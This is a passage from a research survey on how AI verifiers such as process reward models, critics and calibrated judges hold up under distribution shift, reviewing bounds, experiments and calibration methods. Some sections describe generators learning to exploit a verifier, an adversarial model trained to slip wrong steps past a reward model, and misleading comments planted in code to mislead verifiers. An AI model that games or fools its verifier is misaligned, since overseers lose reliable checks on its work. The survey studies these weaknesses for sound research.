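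These classifiers can barely distinguish the two sets, so Δ is tiny. One of them labels every old input correctly and another labels every new input correctly, but the first is wrong on nearly all the new inputs, and λ is close to 1.

A verifier that relied only on surface features would have the same problem. Suppose the solutions from its old generator were fluent and right, while those from a new generator are equally fluent but wrong. Unlabelled examples would show no difference in fluency, and the verifier would accept the wrong solutions as confidently as the right ones.

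The same paper examines reweighting, which gives more influence to the old examples that most resemble the new ones. Reweighting can make a classifier much better in one case and much worse in another, even though the available data look the same in both.

Labelled examples from the new distribution restore the ordinary guarantee. If a verifier makes no mistakes on 300 independent solutions from that distribution, its error rate on the distribution is below 1% with 95% confidence. The developer doesn't need to estimate TV, Δ or λ, but has to repeat the test whenever the distribution changes.

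### A bound for process reward models

In June 2026, a preprint applied total variation distance to PRMs. Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to explain why PRMs trained on formal logic and machine-checked proofs, as in a method called FoVer, also get better at checking ordinary reasoning. Leaving out terms that shrink as the training set grows, their bound is

new error ≤ training error + δ + *D* + 2*D*κ.

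Here δ is the share of training labels that are wrong. The preprint calls it "accuracy" but defines it as an error rate. *D* is the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new reasoning steps, and κ limits how sharply the verifier's score can change when a step changes slightly. If the standard of correctness is fixed, *D* alone covers the effect of the shift, so the κ term only loosens the bound.

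Formal tools can keep δ close to zero, but the preprint gives no way to measure *D*. Almost no reasoning step could come from both a formal logic exercise and an ordinary prose argument, so *D* must be close to 1 in the case the preprint is meant to explain. The bound then allows an error of 100%. Even with *D* = 0.3 and κ = 1, it allows at least 90%. More training data doesn't help, because it reduces neither *D* nor κ.

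The reported experiments don't support the bound, because some of their values contradict the preprint's theorem. No term in the bound is negative, so it can't be smaller than *D*, but the preprint reports bounds of 23.5% at *D* = 0.25 and 25.2% at *D* = 0.30.

A separate formula for best-of-N is also wrong as stated. Suppose 0.1% of samples outscore every correct solution, solutions are one step long, and the generator is right 10% of the time. At N = 100, the formula gives a failure rate of at most 0.5%, but the true rate is 9.5%.

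These faults don't cast doubt on the transfer itself, but they suggest that an explanation has to involve what the verifier learned about reasoning. From the distance between the texts alone, we would expect almost no transfer.

### Learning when nothing stays fixed

When a verifier guides a generator, each verdict can change what the generator writes next, so there may be no single new distribution to measure. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes no assumption about where solutions come from. In each round, the verifier sees a problem and a step-by-step solution, and either names the first wrong step or accepts the solution. An expert then reveals the right verdict, and the verifier updates. The theory bounds the verifier's total number of mistakes, even if an adversary chooses every solution.

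A verifier that looks for the first error in a chain of reasoning can make two kinds of mistake. In a soundness mistake, it places the error too late or misses it, and so accepts a wrong step. In a completeness mistake, it places the error too early, and so rejects a correct step. Accepting a wrong step is usually worse because later steps build on it, whereas a generator can try again after a correct step is rejected.

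Suppose one of a million candidate verifiers is perfect, but the learner doesn't know which. It can follow the majority of the candidates that have made no mistakes so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, the learner rules out at least half of the remaining candidates, so it makes at most 19 mistakes.

A learner that must never accept a wrong step has a much harder task. It can accept a step only if every remaining candidate accepts it, and each wrongful rejection may eliminate just one candidate. The table shows how much allowing a few soundness mistakes can help. Its upper limits, calculated from a formula in the paper, hold for any class of a million candidates.

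| Soundness mistakes allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

In an extreme case, each candidate verifier rejects exactly one solution, and no two reject the same one. A learner that must avoid all soundness mistakes may wrongly reject 999,999 solutions before it finds the bad one. A learner that instead accepts every solution makes only one mistake, because the expert's correction identifies the perfect verifier.

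The soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension controls learnability. It is defined by a game in which an adversary shows the learner one step at a time and declares every verdict wrong, as long as at least one candidate verifier remains consistent with all the answers so far. For a given budget of soundness mistakes, the dimension is the largest total number of mistakes the adversary can force. Balcan and colleagues prove that one algorithm never makes more mistakes than this and that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer.

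The dimension varies greatly between tasks. In a river-crossing puzzle with unknown rules, a verifier can keep a list of legal moves, reject any move not on the list, and add each legal move that it wrongly rejects. It never accepts an illegal move, and it makes at most one mistake for each legal move it has to add. But for some infinite classes, a verifier with too small a soundness budget can keep rejecting correct steps forever.

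A limit on total mistakes doesn't restrict when they happen. A verifier might judge a thousand easy problems correctly and then make all 19 mistakes on the first harder ones. The guarantee also depends on the expert's corrections, so it doesn't apply to a verifier that runs without them after training.

### Making a weak generator reliable

Balcan and colleagues also show how a verifier can improve a generator. They call a generator α-good on a problem if, after any correct partial solution it produces, its next step is correct with probability at least α. If α is 50%, the generator's chance of writing a correct 20-step solution in one attempt may be as low as about one in a million.

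With a perfect verifier, the generator can retry each step until it gets that step right. With up to 16 attempts per step, the chance that it fails on at least one of the 20 steps is about 0.03%. Several generators can also work together, with one supplying the calculus and another the geometry, as long as at least one of them is good enough at each step.

For a learned verifier, let *M*ₛ and *M*꜀ be its limits on soundness and completeness mistakes, and let γ be the share of problems on which the generator is α-good. With probability 1 − δ over the training, the combined system satisfies

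probability of a wrong solution ≤ ε · *M*ₛ / (*M*ₛ + *M*꜀),

probability of "I don't know" ≤ (1 − γ) + ε + δ.

The developer chooses ε and δ, and smaller values require more training problems. With *M*ₛ = 1, *M*꜀ = 99, γ = 80%, ε = 10% and δ = 1%, the system gives a wrong solution to at most 0.1% of problems and no answer to at most 31%. The algorithm would train on about 8,000 problems and test on others. The training problems alone could need 2.6 million step labels, about three times as many as PRM800K contains.

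### How far language models meet the assumptions

The most demanding assumption is that the class contains a perfect verifier. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that the class may lack one and that human labels may be noisy, but leave both cases to future work. Both seem likely for language models. Even PRM800K's human labels contain many errors, and no known model grades difficult proofs perfectly.

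Getting expert feedback is another obstacle, because grading proofs step by step is slow. The paper offers an easier alternative for problems with only a few correct solutions, where a complete list of those solutions can replace the expert. That could work for some puzzles, but the same proof can be written in countless ways.

The theory also assumes that an expert can judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. This assumption suits most calculations but fits omissions less well, such as the missing case in GPT-4o's solution to the Paul and Jesse problem. A step can also be valid without helping to solve the problem, so the α-good condition makes sense only if the expert judges whether each step makes progress as well as whether it is correct.

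On hard problems, the generator may have almost no chance of finding the next step. The theorem allows for this through γ, but the system then mostly answers "I don't know".

The guarantee for the combined system also assumes that the problems come from one fixed distribution. It covers changes caused by the generator reacting to verdicts within a problem, but not a move from school mathematics to olympiad proofs. The generator's parameters must stay fixed too, so the theorem doesn't cover reinforcement learning that updates the generator.

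Finally, the algorithms keep track of every verifier still consistent with the evidence, and Balcan and colleagues say these algorithms may not be computationally efficient. Developers train language models by adjusting billions of parameters in small steps, and this process doesn't rule out half of the remaining candidates after each mistake. The mistake limits therefore don't apply to language-model verifiers trained in the usual way.

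### What a fixed training set can miss

One result in the paper is a warning, so it doesn't depend on real verifiers meeting all these conditions. It concerns a verifier trained only on recordings of a generator working with a perfect verifier. These recordings don't show what the generator does after a wrongful rejection, because a perfect verifier never makes one.

Balcan and colleagues construct a generator that proposes a particular wrong step half the time after the verifier rejects a correct one. That wrong step is almost certainly absent from the recordings used to train the verifier. The verifier may then accept it, so a completeness mistake that looks harmless can lead to a soundness mistake.

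A verifier learned from *m* recordings, within a class of VC dimension *d*, provably must either reject correct steps at a constant rate, however large *m* is, or accept wrong ones at a rate of at least order *d*/*m*. If the verifier instead trains on conversations shaped by its own verdicts, with an expert correcting it, it accepts wrong steps at a rate of about 1/*m*, ignoring logarithmic factors, and rejects correct ones at a rate of about *d*/*m*.

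The generator in this proof is artificial, and nobody has measured how often language models behave like it. But when a verifier rejects a model's correct step, the model has to propose a different one, and the replacement may well contain a kind of error that was absent from the verifier's training data.

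## Which ways of training a verifier make it hold up under shift?

A test that changes the problems, generators and errors together can't show which part of a verifier's training made it robust. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained code verifiers of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on easy comparisons between programs written by weak generators, then tested each kind of shift separately.

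### One shift at a time

Eight open models from four families wrote Python, C++ and Java solutions to 4,903 competitive programming problems, each with about 25 tests. Each family included a weaker model, such as Llama-3.1-8B, and a stronger one, such as Llama-3.1-70B. The verifier reads a problem and two to five programs by the same model, without running them, and has to pick the only one that passes every test. The test sets contain equal numbers of questions with two, three, four and five programs, so a random choice is right 32.1% of the time.

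The training set has 50,000 lists of programs written by the weaker generators, in which the wrong programs pass at most half of their tests. The test sets use different problems, and each shifted set also changes one other thing. One uses stronger generators, whose wrong programs still pass at most half of their tests. Another has near-correct programs, which pass 70 to 90% of their tests. The third adds misleading text to familiar programs. For example, a wrong program may come with a claim that it is the competition's official solution, or a correct one with a comment saying it contains a mistake.

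The table shows how often the verifiers trained with the full method picked the correct program.

| Verifier size (parameters) | Familiar programs | Stronger generators | Near-correct programs | Altered programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 49.6% | 46.1% | 40.7% | 41.0% |
| 7 billion | 74.8% | 67.3% | 53.1% | 65.0% |
| 14 billion | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% | 83.7% |

Larger verifiers are more accurate on every set, and the largest also keeps more of its advantage over chance. On altered programs, the 14-billion-parameter verifier keeps 92% of that advantage, compared with 51% for the smallest. Near-correct programs reduce the advantage most at every size, and even the largest verifier keeps only 62% of it on them.

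For the largest verifier, roughly a quarter of that loss comes from missing answers, which count as wrong. It gave a readable answer on 97.7% of familiar lists but only 90.4% of near-correct ones. Among readable answers, its accuracy was about 90% on familiar programs and 74% on near-correct ones.

A verifier that supplies rewards also has to rank incorrect programs in the right order. Venkatkrishna and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. The largest verifier scored 0.60 on familiar programs and on programs by stronger generators, but 0.31 on near-correct programs.

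### What each part of the training adds

The full method is reinforcement learning. The verifier writes 16 answers for each list, with up to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning each, and earns a reward for naming the correct program. It learns from both its right and wrong answers, and the answers always come from its latest version. The researchers then trained other verifiers, removing one of these features each time. The table shows how many points each removal lowered the score, averaged over the four test sets.

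| Ingredient removed | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written reasoning | 9.0 | 15.0 | 26.3 |
| Training on the verifier's latest answers | 23.3 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Learning from wrong answers | 12.1 | 12.3 | 13.3 |

Long reasoning matters most for the largest verifier, although the first row overstates its effect because the verifiers with short reasoning started from ordinary instruction-trained models, while the others started from models already trained to reason. Keeping the reasoning model and only lowering its token limit to about 4,000 still caused a loss of 17.9 points at 14 billion parameters, more than removing either of the other ingredients did.

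The second row compares the full method with training on answers collected in advance. The smallest verifier trained this way was right only 21.1% of the time, which is worse than chance, but it gave a readable answer only 43% of the time. About half of its readable answers were right, compared with about 45% for the full method's smallest verifier and 44% for the smallest one trained without wrong answers. At this size, both ingredients seem mainly to teach the verifier to finish with an answer. The comparison isn't exact, because the lists that a verifier manages to answer may be easier.

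At 14 billion parameters, nearly all answers are readable, so the differences come more from judgment. They also vary by kind of shift, as the points lost by the largest verifier show.

| Ingredient removed | Familiar programs | Stronger generators | Near-correct programs | Altered programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written reasoning | 24.6 | 28.5 | 22.7 | 29.4 |
| Training on the verifier's latest answers | 5.5 | 9.3 | −0.7 | 12.6 |
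| Learning from wrong answers | 12.5 | 17.6 | 1.6 | 21.6 |

The latest answers and the wrong answers help more with new generators and misleading text than a test on familiar programs would suggest. Neither makes much difference on near-correct programs, where the same test would overstate their value. Only reasoning helps substantially there, perhaps because a verifier has to trace a nearly correct program in detail to find the inputs on which it fails.

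Training on answers collected in advance costs about 7 dollars per step at this size, compared with 37 dollars for the full method. A developer who mainly expects subtler errors could save four fifths of the money with almost no loss in performance. One who expects new generators or manipulated programs has more reason to pay for the full method.

Training the smallest verifiers on a more varied dataset, an equal mixture of all four kinds of list, made surprisingly little difference. For three versions of the training method that use less compute, scores on the shifted sets changed by about a point or less. Verifiers this small may not be able to use the extra variety, and the researchers didn't repeat the experiment with larger ones.

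A good score on familiar programs also doesn't guarantee robustness. After the full training, Olmo3-7B, a model from a different family, scored 86.2% on familiar programs, close to the 14-billion-parameter verifier's 88.0%. With stronger generators, its score fell by 12 points to 74.1%, while the larger verifier's fell by 4. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of this difference could be chance.

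Venkatkrishna and colleagues also used the verifiers to choose among 16 programs for each of 1,055 other programming problems. Random selection picked a correct program 15.6% of the time, compared with 24.8% for the largest fully trained verifier and 26.2% for running the tests. That verifier achieved 87% of the possible gain over random selection, and the smallest achieved 41%. The generator was one of the weaker models from the training set, so this result shows that the verifier can handle new problems, but not whether it can handle new generators.

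### Why stronger generators did so little damage

Venkatkrishna and colleagues note that the small loss on stronger generators contrasts with *Variation in Verification*, where Qwen2.5-72B's true negative rate fell from 68% to 17%. The two experiments differ in several ways, probably most importantly in their choice of errors.

*Aletheia* limits the stronger generators' wrong programs to those that fail at least half their tests, which makes them as clearly wrong as the weaker generators' programs. This isolates the effect of changing the generator, but it excludes the subtle mistakes that may make strong generators hard to check. Iyengar found that strong models' wrong programs pass standard tests more often. The near-correct set does contain subtler errors, all by weaker generators, and the largest verifier loses 21 points on it, compared with 4 on the stronger generators' programs. The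 kind of error therefore seems to matter much more than which generator made it.

The verifiers also had different tasks. Those in *Variation in Verification* accepted or rejected a single solution, while those in *Aletheia* chose among several, given that exactly one was correct. Leniency toward polished work can lower the true negative rate in the first task without affecting the choice in the second, because the correct program may still get the highest score.

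The gap between weak and strong generators was also fairly modest. Within each family, the stronger model scored 5 to 13 points higher on a standard coding benchmark, and all eight models are now about two years old. Unlike most of the verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested, these had special training and reasoned at length. When Zhou and colleagues did let verifiers reason at length, the true negative rate fell less steeply. The small fall was also on code, whereas one steep fall was on mathematics.

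Venkatkrishna and colleagues didn't test near-correct programs from stronger generators, so we don't know whether the two effects add up. They also didn't ask their verifiers to judge one program at a time, so their results wouldn't reveal any leniency. Until someone tests these changes one by one, the small loss is good evidence that a trained verifier can choose among a stronger model's programs when the wrong ones are clearly wrong, but much weaker evidence that it would catch that model's typical mistakes.

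### Writing out the reasoning

Other training methods have had narrower tests. The gains below come from the papers that introduced each method, and the researchers usually trained or ran the competing verifiers themselves.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, built a generative PRM called ThinkPRM. They had a reasoning model check solutions from PRM800K step by step and kept 1,000 written checks whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step. They fine-tuned other reasoning models on these checks, which contain about 8,000 step labels. For comparison, they trained a discriminative PRM from the same starting model on all 712,000 labels in their copy of PRM800K.

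Both PRMs were trained only on mathematics. ThinkPRM outperformed the discriminative PRM by 8% on a subset of the science questions in GPQA-Diamond and by 4.5% on programming problems. The science result is not very precise, because the full GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so a gain of 8% on a subset comes from at most 16 questions.

ThinkPRM writes out its reasoning, but it was also trained on about 1% as many labels as the discriminative PRM. Lighter training on mathematics may preserve more of what the starting model knew about physics and programming. Training a discriminative PRM on the same 8,000 labels would help to separate the effect of written reasoning from the effect of lighter training.

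The training partly taught the models how to deliver a verdict. Before fine-tuning, the reasoning models often repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens, or solved the problem without judging the solution. Rewording the prompt slightly could change the score by 3 to 4 points. Fine-tuning raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by over 70 points on hard parts of ProcessBench, far more than improved mathematical ability alone could plausibly explain.

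*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares written and direct judgments more closely, but for value models, or critics, which estimate a partial solution's chance of success. That chance depends on the generator as well as on the solution so far. A strong generator may recover from a mistake that a weak one couldn't, so a critic's estimate doesn't measure correctness.

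Their generative critic reasons about the partial solution and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the generator's size and average success rate. It first learns from reasoning written by GPT-5, then from reinforcement learning, where its reward is

1 − (*r* − *v*)².

Here *v* is the critic's estimate, from 0 to 1, and *r* is 1 if the generator's final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The table shows the mean squared error of this critic's estimates and a discriminative critic's, relative to the generator's measured success rate. The researchers measured that rate by having the generator finish each solution several times.

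| Problems | Shift from training | Discriminative critic | Generative critic | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH-500 | Mild | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Moderate | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA | High | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The generative critic's advantage is about twice as large on unfamiliar problems as on familiar ones. The errors in different rows aren't comparable, because if a generator almost always fails on a set of problems, a critic can get a low error by always predicting failure. That may be why both critics have lower errors on the AIME, a difficult competition, than on the familiar problems.

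The success rate in the prompt may also have helped the generative critic. In a separate test, removing the information about the generator raised the error only from 0.051 to 0.058. But knowing the average success rate could matter more on a new set of problems, where the rate may differ greatly from that in training.

Shan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect generative critics to have an advantage. A discriminative critic does a fixed amount of computation in sequence before it outputs a number, while a generative critic can do more by writing more. This explanation fits their experiments, in which discriminative critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters all had similar errors, while generative critics improved steadily with size. A direct score may still be enough for errors that are easy to spot.

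Together with *Aletheia*, these results make written reasoning the best-supported way for a verifier to handle new problems and subjects. They provide less evidence about how a verifier holds up when a generator trains against it. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the generator learned to exploit a verifier that wrote out its reasoning, while a discriminative verifier stayed reliable.

### An opponent that looks for weaknesses

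A fixed training set contains only errors that someone has already collected. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) instead trains a second model to produce new errors for the process reward model (PRM) to detect. The second model rewrites a correct step from a MATH solution. Its reward is 1 if the new step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the PRM rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM's reward is 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one.

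The two models take turns, each training for five updates while the other stays fixed. As the PRM learns to detect obvious errors, the opponent has to produce subtler ones. Half of the reasoning steps the PRM trains on are correct, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the opponent. Including the earlier versions keeps the PRM from forgetting old kinds of error.

Juneja and colleagues then used the PRM to guide four larger models as they solved problems. They compared it with the strongest competing PRM, which was trained on labels from a tree search over possible solutions. On MATH-500, which resembles the training data, the adversarial PRM did worse by an average of 0.9 points. It did better on less familiar problems, by 5.2 points on OlympiadBench, 3.1 on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and about 2 on the AMC and AIME competitions. On university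 science problems, it did better by 1.7 points with gpt-oss-120B as the solver and 1.2 with gpt-oss-20B.

The gain averages about 3.1 points across the four unfamiliar mathematics benchmarks. The paper reports 5.3, but some of its averages don't match its individual results. For example, with Gemma-3-27B as the solver, the listed averages for the two PRMs differ by 12.6 points, although the gain on any single benchmark is at most 6.4. The individual results still suggest that adversarial training helps most under shift, but by less than 5.3 points.

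A more serious weakness is that the method can label a valid step as wrong. A program compares the rewritten step with the reference solution, using measures such as similarity of wording, matching numbers and the order of operations, and a valid step in an unusual form can fail this comparison. If the PRM correctly accepts such a step, it loses a point and the opponent earns one. This rewards the opponent for producing valid steps that the program mislabels. The training could therefore make a PRM even more biased against unfamiliar methods, a problem that Mazdarani and Toxtli found in other verifiers.

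The theory behind the method doesn't remove this risk. Juneja and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither model can improve on alone, but they don't claim that training a real network reaches it. Even at an equilibrium, the PRM would be prepared for the errors that this opponent can write into MATH solutions, and a generator's natural mistakes on a research proof may be quite different.

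### Labels from formal tools

Formal tools can label steps without relying on similar wording or a final answer. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FoVer, a method that trains a PRM on steps written in formal logic, which software can check exactly. The PRM is then applied to ordinary text.

Suppose a problem states that A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. A solution first infers B from A and "A implies B", which is valid. It then infers C from B and "A implies B", which is invalid because the step should cite "B implies C". Z3, an automatic logic solver, checks each step by searching for a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. It finds no such case for the first step, but for the second it finds the case where A and B are true and C is false. The final conclusion, C, is still correct,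 so a method that labels steps by the final answer could easily miss the mistake.

Kamoi and colleagues labelled 40,000 reasoning steps, half of them correct and half wrong. They used Z3 to check logic problems and Isabelle, a proof checker, to check formal proofs about grade-school word problems. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on these labels and tested them on ProcessBench. The scores below give the chance that a verifier rates a random correct step above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

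| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 70.0% | 67.4% | 68.3% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 81.2% | 76.4% | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 75.5% | 78.2% | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 86.6% | 88.0% | 84.0% | 84.5% |

The gain on the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH is about as large as on GSM8K, even though the mathematics in the training data was grade-school level. This suggests that the PRMs learned something general about whether a step follows. Rahman and Alsharari's bound doesn't explain how, since it gives no guarantee for texts this different.

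The benefit was much smaller when the PRMs were used to choose among seven solutions. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with the Llama PRM and from 64.8% to 66.2% with the Qwen PRM. A verifier can't improve the result when all seven solutions are right or all are wrong, and ranking steps correctly doesn't always change which solution is chosen. On MATH, accuracy with the Llama PRM was slightly lower after training than before.

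Kamoi and colleagues also report gains on tasks far from the training data, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. On these tasks, PRMs trained with FoVer were competitive with PRMs trained on human or sampled labels for mathematics. FoVer is appealing partly because it gets similar results from cheaper labels.

Transfer from symbolic problems isn't always this strong. The PRM in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* reached only 19.2 on ProcessBench. That benchmark requires locating the first error, which is much harder than ranking pairs of steps, so this result may be compatible with FoVer's. FoVer's better rankings don't guarantee that a fixed threshold will work on new problems.

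Exact labels also have a narrow scope, because Z3, like Lean, can't check whether its formal premises describe the original problem. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) addresses this by training PRMs to judge translations into formal logic. If a partial translation can't be parsed, or contradicts itself when the problem has a solution, Z3 alone labels the latest step as bad. Otherwise, a language model labels the step, and a second one settles any conflict between the first model and Z3. This covers errors that a solver can't detect, but it brings back the uncertain labels that formal tools were meant to avoid.

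### Keeping up with the generator

The cheapest way to keep a verifier from becoming outdated as its generator learns might be to use the generator itself as the verifier. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a model trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The trained model nevertheless implies a score for each response,

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)),

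where π is the trained model, π₀ is the model before training and β is a constant. A response scores highly if training made it more likely.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found this implicit score less robust than a separate, explicit reward model at judging preferences about chat responses and summaries. The two were about equally accurate on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, by an average of 3% and at most 7%. After two further rounds of training with the explicit model, generators won 13.9% of comparisons with GPT-4's responses, versus 11.1% with the implicit score.

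Lin and colleagues tested small models on judging preferences and left reasoning to future work. PRIME later applied a similar implicit score to reasoning steps. It updates the scorer continually, which could make up for the weaker generalization.

Shan and colleagues also update the generative critic and its generator together after each batch of solutions, so the critic's estimates follow the generator's changing ability. The resulting generator averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% with a discriminative critic and 50.2% with no critic. Each round of training used about 2.1 times the resources of the standard method with a discriminative critic.

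A critic's mistakes are also less dangerous than a verifier's, but only when the reward comes from an answer key. The critic then only estimates how much each part of the solution contributed to that reward, so an inaccurate critic can slow learning but doesn't reward wrong final answers.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a proof verifier that was retrained as the proofs it graded became harder. DeepSeek first trained the verifier on proofs that human experts had graded, then used it to reward a generator. As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to grade, so the verifier examined each new proof many times. A model then checked whether the flaws it reported were real. DeepSeek used the confirmed flaws, and the proofs in which repeated checks found none, to create new training labels for the verifier.

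This approach replaces some expert grading with more computation and lets the verifier learn from the generator's current mistakes. The final system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. That score reflects the whole system, so it doesn't show how much renewing the verifier contributed or how well the verifier would grade another generator's proofs.

Repeated checking works best for flaws that the verifier finds some of the time. If the verifier has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw in each independent check, 64 checks will find it 99.9% of the time. If the verifier never notices that kind of flaw, the faulty proof becomes a training example of a correct proof, unless human experts continue to grade some of the proofs the verifier accepts.

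## Can a verifier detect its own limits, and what other checks can cover for it?

A verifier that outputs a score can leave some cases undecided, which researchers call abstention. For example, a developer can set it to accept solutions that score above 0.9, reject those below 0.1, and send the rest to a human expert. Abstention works well if most of the verifier's mistakes get scores in the middle of the range.

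A verifier may not detect its own limits on new inputs. The table shows how a hypothetical system judges 1,000 solutions to familiar problems and then 1,000 solutions to harder ones.

| Score | Familiar problems | Of these, correct | Harder problems | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 (accepted) | 500 | 485 | 400 | 170 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 (sent to the human) | 200 | 110 | 150 | 20 |
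| Below 0.1 (rejected) | 300 | 5 | 450 | 10 |

If the human makes no mistakes, the system makes 20 errors on the familiar problems and 240 on the harder ones. Of those 240, 230 are wrong solutions that the verifier accepted with high scores. The human's workload falls from 200 cases to 150, so tracking it would not reveal the increase in errors.

Verifiers also make confident mistakes on familiar inputs. The discriminative verifier that gave the miscalculation of Tim's streaming bill a score of 0.999 had been trained on exactly that kind of problem.

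### Overconfident PRMs

A threshold of 0.9 is easy to interpret only if the verifier's scores are well calibrated. LeVine and colleagues' reward model was less well calibrated on translated summaries. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) found that process reward models are badly overconfident on hard problems.

They treated a PRM's score as the probability that the generator will reach the right answer if it continues from the current step. To estimate the true probability, they had the generator continue from that step repeatedly. The table gives the expected calibration error of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B before and after they retrained it.

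| Generator | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME 2024–25, before | AIME 2024–25, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9% | 9.4% | 23.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 8.6% | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 11.0% | 8.6% | 50.8% | 6.9% |

Most of the original error was overestimation, partly because the PRM receives no information about the generator, whose strength also affects the chance of success.

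Park and colleagues retrained the PRM's output layer on continuations of solutions to 500 MATH problems, so that it predicts quantiles of the success probability instead of a single number. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate, which the true probability should exceed nine times out of ten. Simpler methods that apply one correction to every score did worse on the AIME, because their correction doesn't depend on the content of the problem.

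The researchers used the cautious estimate to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a chance *C* of getting at least one correct solution requires about

log(1 − *C*) / log(1 − *p*)

attempts. For *C* = 99%, that is 90 attempts at *p* = 0.05 but only 2 at *p* = 0.9. A PRM that estimates 0.9 when the truth is 0.05 would stop the system after two attempts, with a 10% chance of success.

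Similarly, with the original scores, the system took barely more than one of its 64 permitted samples per problem, so it did no better than a single attempt. After calibration, Llama-3.1-8B reached 62.2% on MATH-500 with 36% of the samples, compared with 64.4% with all 64 and 46.6% with one.

The results on the AIME are less impressive than the calibration errors suggest. Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of these problems, so a PRM that always predicted failure would have almost no calibration error. The calibrated system also used 91 to 100% of its samples on the AIME, so it correctly rated the problems as hard for these generators but hardly distinguished between them.

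Like the critics in the previous section, these PRMs estimate how likely a solution is to reach the right answer, not whether its reasoning is correct, so even well-calibrated scores don't help much in checking a proof.

### Moving a calibration to a new subject

The test of the retrained PRM covered only a shift from one set of mathematics problems to another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested larger shifts with language models that state their confidence in an answer as a number. They fitted a correction to these confidence scores on one of eight subjects, which ranged from grade-school mathematics to summarisation, and applied it to another.

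The table shows how often each of several corrections made the judge's probabilities less accurate, measured by mean squared error. Among these, temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by a constant, and Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a constant and adds another.

| Correction | 24 labels from the old subject | 16 labels from the new subject |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
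| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

Calibrating with a few labels from the new subject worked better than using a larger number from the old one, especially for Platt scaling. Each test used only 24 answers and most of the judges were small, so the difference for temperature scaling could easily be chance. The pattern for Platt scaling also held for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the study. Fitting the correction on another subject made its probabilities worse on average, while fitting it on 16 labels from the new subject never did.

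Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new subject from unlabelled answers alone. Suppose a judge gives every new answer the same score. Without labels, the developer can't tell whether a quarter of the answers are right or three quarters are. Any probability the developer assigns will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of those two cases.

### Conformal prediction

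Conformal prediction can guarantee a limit on how often a verifier accepts wrong solutions, even if its scores aren't calibrated. For example, the verifier could score 99 solutions that experts have identified as wrong, then accept a new solution only if at most four of them score as high or higher. If the new solution is also wrong and comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance of being in the top five, so the verifier's TNR is at least 95% when averaged over possible sets of 99. A poor verifier can also meet this guarantee, but it will reject many correct solutions.

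The argument requires the old and new wrong solutions to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. If the 99 old solutions came from a weak generator and the new one comes from a strong generator whose wrong solutions score higher, the new one will be in the top five more than 5% of the time.

*ConformalGuard* (2026) applies the method to email and bounds the damage by the target error plus the total variation distance. This bound has the same form as the distance bound in the theory section, and a developer can rarely measure the total variation distance.

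The guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), a model produced sets of answers that were supposed to include the right one 90% of the time. When other models unanimously gave a wrong answer, the rate fell to 74%. A verifier that reads other verifiers' verdicts before giving its own may have the same weakness.

When the calibration data do match, a few examples can be enough. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compares two ways of using 25 labelled examples to set a threshold meant to catch 90% of unfaithful citations. An ordinary threshold caught 85%, and a conformal one caught 92%. After a shift, recalibrating on errors from the deployed system restored the guarantee but gave human reviewers more cases to check.

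### A test of abstention in October 2026

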